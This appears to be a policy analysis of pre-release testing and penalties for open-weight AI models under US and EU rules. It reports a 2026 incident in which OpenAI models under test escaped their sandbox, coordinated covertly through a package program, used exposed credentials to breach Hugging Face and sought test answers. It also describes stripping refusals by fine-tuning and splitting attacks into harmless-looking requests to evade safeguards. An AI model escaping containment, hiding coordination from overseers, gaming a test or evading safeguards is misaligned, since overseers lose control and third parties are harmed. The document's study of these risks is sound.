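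For the gravest harms, the best answer from supporters of free publication is that the state can act against dangerous conduct before an attack. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs genetic material, equipment and time, and possessing a dangerous biological agent without a peaceful reason is already a crime. The state can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, whichever model the buyer used. These controls apply Bommasani's idea of later choke points and leave publication free. However, they depend on other countries adopting similar controls and on models not showing buyers how to avoid them. A cyberattack may have no comparable physical step, though its victims can often repair the damage and fix the vulnerability.

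Convicting the person who started a pandemic would not stop its spread or repair the harm. Buytaert would let the government block a model on clear evidence of such a danger, which again requires a test before publication.

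## What the rules would mean for four open-source projects

A duty to test before publishing would burden some open projects much more than others. Four invented examples illustrate this under S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act, the EU's AI Act and S. 5493, using the chip prices assumed earlier.

A university group trains a language model with 10^24 operations, which takes about $1.4 million of chip time, and publishes the weights, code and data under a licence without restrictions. A volunteer group with $20,000 a year in donations adapts a published model to a regional language. The original model needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the adaptation uses 10^21, or about $1,400 of chip time. A startup trains its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes $280 million of chip time, and publishes the weights. Over three years it has spent $600 million on AI and earned $30 million. The fourth project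 is a site that stores other people's models for download but trains nothing and runs no models for customers.

The table gives each project's duties and its worst penalty. "Unclear" marks the places where a text supports more than one reading.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, with the open-source exemption. Copyright policy and training summary. Up to €15 million | Applies only if the model has a listed trait. It may not then build or keep the model. Up to 20 years in prison |
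| Volunteers | **Unclear.** If the change is "substantial", join the testing programme and hand over materials. At least $1 million a day | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply. If it did, up to €15 million | **Unclear.** The pause may cover changes to a large model, and possession is a crime if the model has a listed trait. Up to 20 years |
| Startup | Applies. Join the testing programme and hand over materials. At least $1 million a day | Applies at the base level. Publish a report. Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Applies in full. Notify, test, reduce risks and document. Up to €15 million | Applies. No development until the pause ends, then a charter. Up to 20 years, forfeiture and dissolution |
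| Host | Probably does not apply, unless "owns" covers stored copies | **Unclear.** No duties before release, but an emergency order might bind it. Up to $10 million a day and 10 years | Does not apply, because the uploader is the provider | **Unclear.** Probably applies to any forbidden model it stores. Up to 20 years |

### The university and the volunteers

Only the AI Act clearly imposes duties on the university. Its model took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the level at which the European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The group already publishes its data, so writing the training summary would take little extra work. A Swiss public consortium has worked in much the same way. It trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

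The choice of licence could matter more to the university than any test. If its lawyers insisted on a licence that bans commercial use, the group would lose the exemption and have to provide full technical documentation. A successor trained with ten times as much computation would reach 10^25 operations, which would also end the exemption and bring the project under the pause in S. 5493.

The volunteers' position under S. 2938 depends on whether their change counts as "substantial". It added less than 0.001% to the computation used to train the original model, but it made the model work well in a new language, which can help people, including criminals, who could not use it before. The minimum fine for a single day is 50 times what the group raises in a year. Joining the testing programme would not remove the group's legal risk, because the Secretary could ask for the original training data,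 which the volunteers have never had.

European law is much more lenient toward them. They would normally become a provider only if they used 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 40,000 times their actual total. Even if the original developer had kept its own operation count secret, the limit would be more than 3,000 times their total.

### The startup and the host

All four texts apply to the startup. It would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after 5% of its training, which is the fifth day of a 90-day run. It would therefore have to notify the Commission while it still knew little about the finished model. The maximum fine of €15 million is more than the startup earns in a year.

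S. 2938 sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act makes that amount the maximum. If the startup published its weights and took 30 days to comply, it would owe at least $30 million under S. 2938, or three years of its revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act it would owe at most $30 million, and a court could impose a small fraction of that. The Act also lets the startup give the model to outside evaluators before publishing a report, because sharing a model mainly to develop or test it does not count as deployment.

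An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be a greater danger to the startup than a late report. The startup would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order could last 45 days in all, which is a long time for a company with investors waiting and no other product. Until the Secretary made the order final, no court could suspend it except on a constitutional claim.

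Few startups train models this large. Arcee AI, a small Silicon Valley company, spent much of its remaining cash on one open-weight model and finished the main training run in 33 days, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Reaching 10^26 operations in that time would have taken about 87,000 H100 chips at the efficiency assumed earlier. Arcee had far less money than the biggest laboratories, so its model was almost certainly below the American thresholds. The invented startup is more like Reflection AI, which has raised more than $2 billion and plans to release its first open model.

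The rules' effect on the host is the least clear of the four. S. 2938 gives it no clear duties now, but the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight would have to propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. According to LegisLetter, this may signal future scrutiny of companies that supply computing. If an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act applied to the host, the host could comply by taking the file down.

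S. 5493 would be much harder to obey. Hugging Face already stores two million open models, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). One employee who spent a minute on each would need about 17 years of full-time work, and nobody can tell in a minute whether a model is good at deception or virus design. Under a recklessness standard, the host would not have to check every file, but it could not safely ignore a credible warning about one of them. Moving the files abroad might not help, because the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. If the government listed the forbidden models, the host would only have to remove known files.

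### Testing costs and the cost of waiting

S. 2938 requires the Energy Department to run the tests and mentions no fee, and the FRONTIER Act charges fees only to large developers. The startup would therefore pay mainly for staff, lawyers and any outside testers it chose to hire. If five employees, each costing $400,000 a year, spent six months on compliance and outside testers charged $1 million, the total would be $2 million, or about 0.7% of the cost of the chip time for the training run. The volunteers could spend their whole yearly budget on 40 hours of legal work at $500 an hour before testing anything.

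Waiting could cost the startup much more than testing. It spends about $200 million a year, so a three-month delay would use up $50 million, 25 times the assumed bill for compliance. Its product would also lose value during the delay. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) over 36 months, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). If the fall was steady, the price dropped by about 28% every three months. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, so a three-month delay would lengthen that gap by more than half.

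S. 2938 sets no deadline for the government, and adding one would help the startup more than lowering the fine. Under the AI Act, the startup would face more paperwork but would not have to wait.

### What the startup survey measured

The best-known figure about the harm to small companies comes from a letter of July 22, 2026, which cited a survey of founders in the investment firm Y Combinator's network. The newly formed Little Tech Association organised the letter and addressed it to the Commerce Secretary and the White House science adviser. Y Combinator signed it with 178 other founders and companies, the Atlantic Council reports.

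Accounts of the result differ. The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half of respondents use open-weight models to power their products. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that nearly half run most of their production on such models, usually through American providers or on their own hardware. A company that uses an open model for one minor feature would count under the first wording but not the second. Exame notes that the association supplied the figure and that nobody had verified it independently. The Atlantic Council's account gives no sample size, response rate or question wording.

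The respondents also probably rely on open models more than most businesses do, because they are Y Combinator founders, whose young companies are often short of cash and quick to try new software. Founders who depend most on open models also had the strongest reason to answer. By comparison, in a SlashData survey of more than 950 developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 51% had put them into production, versus 63% for closed models. Help Net Security describes the 51% as a share of the organisations that use open models. If so, about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production, and fewer would have used one for most of their work. Mozilla also has an interest, since it signed the industry letter against broad restrictions.

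Both surveys asked about using open models, not about publishing them. Most of these companies would have no duties under S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act, because they train no models near 10^26 operations. Companies that "substantially" modify a very large model might be exceptions. The association's letter opposed a ban on foreign open models, especially Chinese ones. Its figure indicates how many companies would be exposed if the supply stopped, but not whether testing before release would stop it. Exame's summary of the letter also includes a principle relevant to testing, that American developers should remain free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk that narrower safeguards could not handle.

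Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die" (The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*). Prices suggest that only some companies would be hit that hard. Mozilla puts the best open model at 60% of the price of the closed leader, so a company that had to switch would pay about two-thirds more for its AI. Its total costs would rise by 13% if AI made up 20% of them, and by 40% if AI made up 60%, an increase many startups could not survive. Hospitals and factories that run open models to keep records on their own machines would lose that arrangement, and a higher budget might not replace it.

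### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game between two companies to study how a rule changes a developer's choices. The developer owns a general model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions). A specialist then pays to improve the model for a particular use, and the two companies split the revenue in shares they negotiate beforehand. A regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open source and a penalty for models that fall short of it.

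This penalty falls on developers that keep their models closed, the reverse of a fine for open release. The AI Act is similar in that it exempts open models from some duties that apply to closed ones.

Suppose the developer chooses between staying almost fully closed and opening exactly as far as the threshold, *t*. Opening costs it a fraction *t* of its fees and a fraction *t* of the cost of documenting and releasing the model. In return it gains some reputation, saves some of the cost of running the model for customers, and avoids the penalty. If the final quality of the model is the same either way, the two choices are equally good when the penalty equals

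*t* × [(*s* − *r* − *c*) × *final quality* + *initial quality*]

Here *s* is the developer's share of revenue, *r* its gain in reputation and *c* its running cost, each per unit of quality, and revenue equals final quality. Suppose the threshold and the developer's share are both 0.5, with reputation at 0.15 and running cost at 0.01, as in an example by Qiu and colleagues. For a model of quality 1, the penalty must reach 0.67, or two-thirds of revenue, before the developer opens. For a model of quality 5, it must reach 3.35. The smallest flat penalty that would move the weaker developer is therefore a fifth of the one needed to move the stronger developer.

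If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If both are too high, the developer withdraws the model. Between these extremes, the effect depends on the model's initial quality. At an openness of 0.5 and with the same values as above, the specialist improves any model by about 0.19. That nearly triples the quality of a model that starts at 0.1, and both companies can end up richer than without the rule. It adds less than 4% to a model that starts at 5, so opening a strong model mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist.

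These results follow from assumptions that the bills' opponents and supporters might both reject. The game has one developer and one specialist, with no rival selling a closed model, so it cannot test the claim that penalties favour large closed companies. Qiu and colleagues chose the constants instead of estimating them from market data. They also treat openness as generally good and leave out harm from misuse, though they acknowledge that a real regulator must consider safety.

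The model can still be applied to a testing rule, because its cost of opening an AI model includes managing safety risks. Compulsory tests for open releases would raise that cost, and developers who gain little from openness would be the first to close. The model also suggests that the European exemption has little influence on the strongest companies, because the paperwork it saves them is small relative to their revenue and their largest AI models do not qualify.

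### Have rules changed what developers publish?

The clearest case is Meta, whose 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the versions that handle images from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about privacy law and training on Europeans' posts, not safety tests. Meta still published the weights for everyone else.

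Open releases have continued under the AI Act. The Commission's first requests for information suggest that some developers ignored the duty to publish a training summary when the Commission could not fine them for it.

Washington debated and rejected a ban on open models in the summer of 2026, Mozilla reports, and in the same weeks a major American laboratory returned to open weights. Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab released open-weight models in July, according to Mint. A Poolside executive told the newsletter Newcomer that the company turned to open models for ideological reasons, in response to the concentration of power in three companies. Business strategy and conviction seem to have mattered more than regulation in these decisions. However, no compulsory federal test was in force, so the decisions show only that the threat of one did not stop these developers.

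### Whether exemptions protect small developers

The claim that penalties favour large closed companies rests partly on the relative burden of compliance and partly on suspicion of those companies' motives. The assumed $2 million for compliance is 20% of the startup's yearly revenue, but 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public and needed to prove that they could make money.

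Exemptions based on computation already address much of the claim. Neither American testing bill applies to the university, and the FRONTIER Act probably exempts the volunteers. Congress could remove the doubt in S. 2938 by counting only the computation that a developer itself used, as SB 53 does. Higher tiers based on revenue also happen to favour open developers. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue, Krikorian writes. A company that gives its weights away can therefore have many users and stay below a revenue threshold.

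An exemption based on the licence would work badly. Under the strict definition of open source, it would cover none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined. Under a loose one, it would cover the university but also Meta and Nvidia, which can afford to test. It would also excuse the largest downloadable models, which an inspector would most want to see.

Exempting small companies does not protect the models they download. If a testing duty led Meta to keep its next model closed, the volunteers would have nothing to adapt, and the founders in Y Combinator's survey would have to buy from a closed competitor or use a Chinese model. Much of the burden could then fall on companies with no legal duties. How likely this is depends mostly on how much the rules burden the few publishers of very large models. A test with a fixed deadline is a small burden, but a test that can drag on for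 months gives them a reason to stop publishing.

Exempting the startup would mean not inspecting a model as large as those the rules are meant to check. Congress could instead lower the startup's costs by funding the Energy Department's tests, setting a deadline of about 30 days, and letting the company publish if the government missed it. The startup would still have to pay its lawyers, but it would know when it could publish.

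## Whether inspection would catch the danger in open models

Testing open models before release is worthwhile only if they add to the danger and the tests can detect what they add. Many supporters of free publication doubt that open models add much, because criminals already have search engines, textbooks and closed models. Some safety researchers doubt that tests can show that a model is safe, because an attacker may later get it to do more than the testers did. The evidence is better on hacking ability, which testers can measure fairly directly, than on biological weapons, where they rely mostly on harmless stand-ins.

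### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what people could already do without it. If an open model tells someone how to grow a common bacterium, and any textbook gives the same answer, the release adds almost no risk, however alarming the exchange looks. The marginal risk is larger if the model can also work out why that person's cultures keep dying, because they would otherwise need a teacher for that.

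*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists seven kinds of misuse, from biological attacks and hacking to voice-cloning scams and sexual images of children, and proposes six steps for judging how much open models add to the danger of each. The steps are to describe the threat, the danger that exists without open models, the defences already in place, the evidence that open models add to the danger, how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and the assumptions behind the answer. Most of the studies the paper reviews left out several of these steps, so they could not establish how much danger open models added. The US Commerce Department reached a similar view in a July 2024 report on widely available weights. It thought the evidence too thin to justify restrictions then, or to rule them out for good, and advised the government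 to keep collecting evidence.

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argued that advanced open models added little to the danger of hacking, because models were poor at inventing attacks unlike those in their training data and because large-scale attacks meet mature defences. It said AI was even less useful for biological weapons, since an attacker must buy, ship and handle specialised materials that the authorities monitor.

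Later evidence has weakened the 2024 claim about hacking. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw. Those models were closed, but open ones have improved too. In October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. This result only partly contradicts the 2024 claim, because attacking a flaw is easier when a published fix helps locate it. The method still gives anyone with $1,000 a way to attack people who have had no chance to update.

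The point about biological materials still holds, because no model can supply a laboratory. But models can lower the skill someone needs to work in a laboratory, and OpenAI tried to measure that effect before its own open release.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI asked before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

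Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment as OpenAI employees and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Researchers first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions held up.

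Next they trained gpt-oss on biology, using public and internal question sets, and taught it to search the web while it worked. In early runs it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The testers measured hacking ability with 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, but the testers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

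The fine-tuned model came close to o3 in biology. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and, with web browsing, roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Fine-tuning improved hacking very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and no model, including o3, succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

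Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, because another open model already matched or nearly matched its scores on most of the tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability level, and the company published the weights.

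Inspectors must remove a model's refusals before testing it, because the refusals can hide dangerous knowledge. In one test with written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version that OpenAI meant to publish scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models in its study, which probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. But the study's training sets were small and its tools simple, so a better attacker might have made the model more capable. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published enough detail for others to check its approach.

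The comparison with o3 also became outdated quickly. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability level, so a score near o3's was reassuring in August 2025. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, against 147 for o3. The two scores are too close to rank, and the index does not measure biology, but an open model had roughly matched o3's general capability within six months.

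Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further flaw in comparing each release only with earlier ones. If a regulator accepts any model that is at most three points better than the best existing open model, ten releases in a row can all pass and together make open models 30 points more capable. They therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk, meaning what the model can do regardless of what else exists, as well as marginal risk.

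### What a passed test can prove

A failed safety test is much stronger evidence of danger than a passed one is of safety. If a model helps testers complete a dangerous task, it has the ability. If it does not help, the testers may have used the wrong instructions, too little computing power or too few attempts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

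Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a large budget, so its result should also apply to a lone amateur with a rented machine, but not to a government weapons laboratory. If the attacker isn't specified, two inspectors could assume different attackers and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

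A rule that forbade release until a developer had proved its model safe could block every capable model indefinitely. A rule like Buytaert's, which blocks a release only on clear evidence of danger, relies on evidence that tests can provide. But it would also let through some dangerous models that had not been tested rigorously enough.

### Safeguards that fine-tuning removes

Opponents of restrictions on open weights point out that closed models can lose their safeguards too. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's servers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid that model's refusals with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and did the same to Meta's open-weight Llama 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the underlying weakness.

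The finding is a good reason to inspect the versions of closed models that customers can make by fine-tuning. It is a weaker reason to exempt open models, because only the owner of a closed model can stop the fine-tuning after release.

Since then, researchers have looked for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach is to train the model so that later attempts to teach it dangerous tasks fail. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged in 2025 that such techniques were still insufficient, because someone could remove the safeguards in a few minutes with a few dozen examples.

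Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data, so that fine-tuning has nothing to uncover. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that such filtering made open-weight models more resistant to tampering. Partial filtering did little for gpt-oss, which did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half and made no such cut for o4-mini. Filtering is also limited because attackers can give the model the missing documents, and because removing hacking knowledge would also remove much of the code-reading skill that programmers want.

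Recent open models have had few safeguards for an inspector to test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and helped to develop software attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. A useful inspection report would therefore state how many dollars and hours it takes to remove the safeguards, instead of recording that they exist.

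### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on one fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the analysis, puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release.

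By December 3, 2026, the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it had matched, was a month older. The gap widens every day until someone publishes a better open model. On that date, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337. On a separate test collection, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

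Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April, was about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

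| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on December 3 | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

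In three to eight months, some open model will probably be able to do whatever the best closed models can do today, so tests of closed models help regulators forecast the danger of open ones. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A six-month gap is too short, though, for a hospital network that takes a year to replace its old equipment.

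### Kimi K3 and the choice of baseline

The testing of Kimi K3 shows what a quick test can reveal before a model's weights are public. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released their first joint results on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights, and updated them in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. In "The Last Ones", it tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

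| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target in ExploitBench | Not given | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost $46, AISI's estimate for a long run with GLM-5.2, the total would be about $1,000. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice failed attempts.

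The danger K3 added depends on which models attackers could already use. K3 got six steps further into the network than the best earlier open model, but four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack. The institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, while the public versions have safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 therefore added more than the scores suggest to what a criminal blocked by Anthropic or OpenAI could do. It added less for a criminal who could get past those blocks, for example by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests.

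A compute threshold could also exempt the most important open models from any compulsory test. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24. The threshold in S. 2938 is 17 to 24 times these figures, so the bill would not have required OpenAI's careful test of gpt-oss, which was voluntary. All three models also fall below the European threshold of 10^25, although the European Commission can designate a smaller model. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, for which Epoch's much rougher estimate is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K3 and later models may have used more computation.

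### The breach of Hugging Face

The most discussed evidence from 2026 comes from an OpenAI test that went wrong in July. To measure how well several of its models could hack, the company had reduced their tendency to refuse and had them attempt ExploitGym, a public set of tasks in which an AI turns software flaws into attacks. The test environment was closed off from the internet except for an internal program that fetched software packages. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models found an unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and went looking for them.

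OpenAI's technical report in August described the scale of the breach. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents used the package program as a message board to share technical information and coordinate without human direction. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

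OpenAI noticed the intrusion on July 19, six days after it ended. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack by having AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on the closed models they tried first blocked the work, so they switched to GLM-5.2, which ran on Hugging Face's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The closed models had also been slower and more expensive, Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

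Supporters of open weights have a good case here. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that attackers already use unrestricted agents and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, so a rule that kept the best open hacking models off the market could have deprived the company of it.

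David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded more broadly that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face did not go that far, writing that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. This solves the problem of refusals for companies that apply in time, but they would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside supplier.

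The breach also supports inspection. OpenAI's models carried out the attack with their refusals reduced, and anyone can cheaply reduce an open-weight model's refusals. If OpenAI had published the research model's weights, a criminal could have deliberately used the same agents to attack Hugging Face, and no company could have switched them off. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claims for open models in defence are overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

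Unlike most victims, Hugging Face has its own AI specialists and computers large enough to run GLM-5.2, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same. The breach also didn't prove that a government inspector would do better than OpenAI. An inspector who removes a model's refusals and asks it to attack must also keep it contained, and OpenAI failed to do that despite having far more experience with its own models.

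### Whether to wait for a warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, argues against acting early. He does not think open weights will be sustainable in the long run, but he expects governments to react strongly after a first serious incident. He predicts that the first AI-assisted hacks would cost billions of dollars without destroying society. Most biological attacks by groups other than states have killed nobody, so the first attackers with AI help would probably kill few people and give warning of worse attacks. Closed models lead open ones by about six months, so their owners would also see some dangers coming.

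Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no attack might occur between the point at which AI makes them slightly worse and the point at which it makes them vastly worse. The size of that problem depends on two unknown numbers. Suppose attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and that the dangerous interval lasts six months. The chance of no attempt in that time, and so no warning, is

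e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 78%

Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent. At two attempts a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 37%, which is still high given that a test would cost a small fraction of the training run. The argument for waiting is stronger for hacking, where attacks happen daily and there have already been warnings. With open weights, a ban after the first attack could stop only later models.

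### What result would settle the matter

The most informative test for biology would be a large experiment in which people with no laboratory training attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a pathogen. Everyone could search the web. One group would have no other help, a second would also have the public versions of closed models, a third the best existing open models, and a fourth the new model after testers had removed its refusals and trained it further. The marginal risk would be how much better the fourth group did than the best of the others.

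Such a trial needs many participants if the effect is small. Suppose 5% succeed with existing tools and 10% with the new model. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 people

Four groups would need more than 1,700 people. If the new model raised success to 20%, about 70 people in each group would be enough. A regulator could therefore afford a test that detects a large increase in danger before a release, but perhaps not one that detects a small increase, which could still matter across thousands of users.

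gpt-oss has been public since August 2025, so researchers can use it to check the reliability of pre-release tests more cheaply. Independent teams could take its weights, keep to the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, and use 2026 methods to try to beat OpenAI's scores on the same questions. If they could not, critics who say that inspection misses what attackers later find would have to explain why. If they easily beat o3's scores, a clean result before release would deserve little trust, and a regulator would have to set its limit well below any level it considered dangerous.

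## Whether penalties could be enforced once weights are public

A fine for releasing an untested model works best if it deters the releaser before publication. Afterwards the state has to pursue copies and the people who hold them, and many people doubt that this would achieve much. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, expects an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because new weights spread worldwide within minutes and "bad actors abroad would simply download them". If 100,000 people hold a file and 99.9% of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to restart the sharing.

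Sceptics also object that the fines would fall on the wrong developers. The strongest open-weight language models are Chinese, though Meta, Nvidia and others also publish some. *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, overstates this by saying that Chinese laboratories supply practically all current open-weight language models. S. 2938 makes no exception for foreign developers, but an American court can collect a fine from Moonshot only if the company has assets within the court's reach. The hypothetical American startup would owe at least $30 million for complying a month late, while Moonshot would probably pay nothing, and the startup's customers could switch to Moonshot's model. An article in Just Security on technological competition with China concludes that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI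 when people on every continent are adapting open weights.

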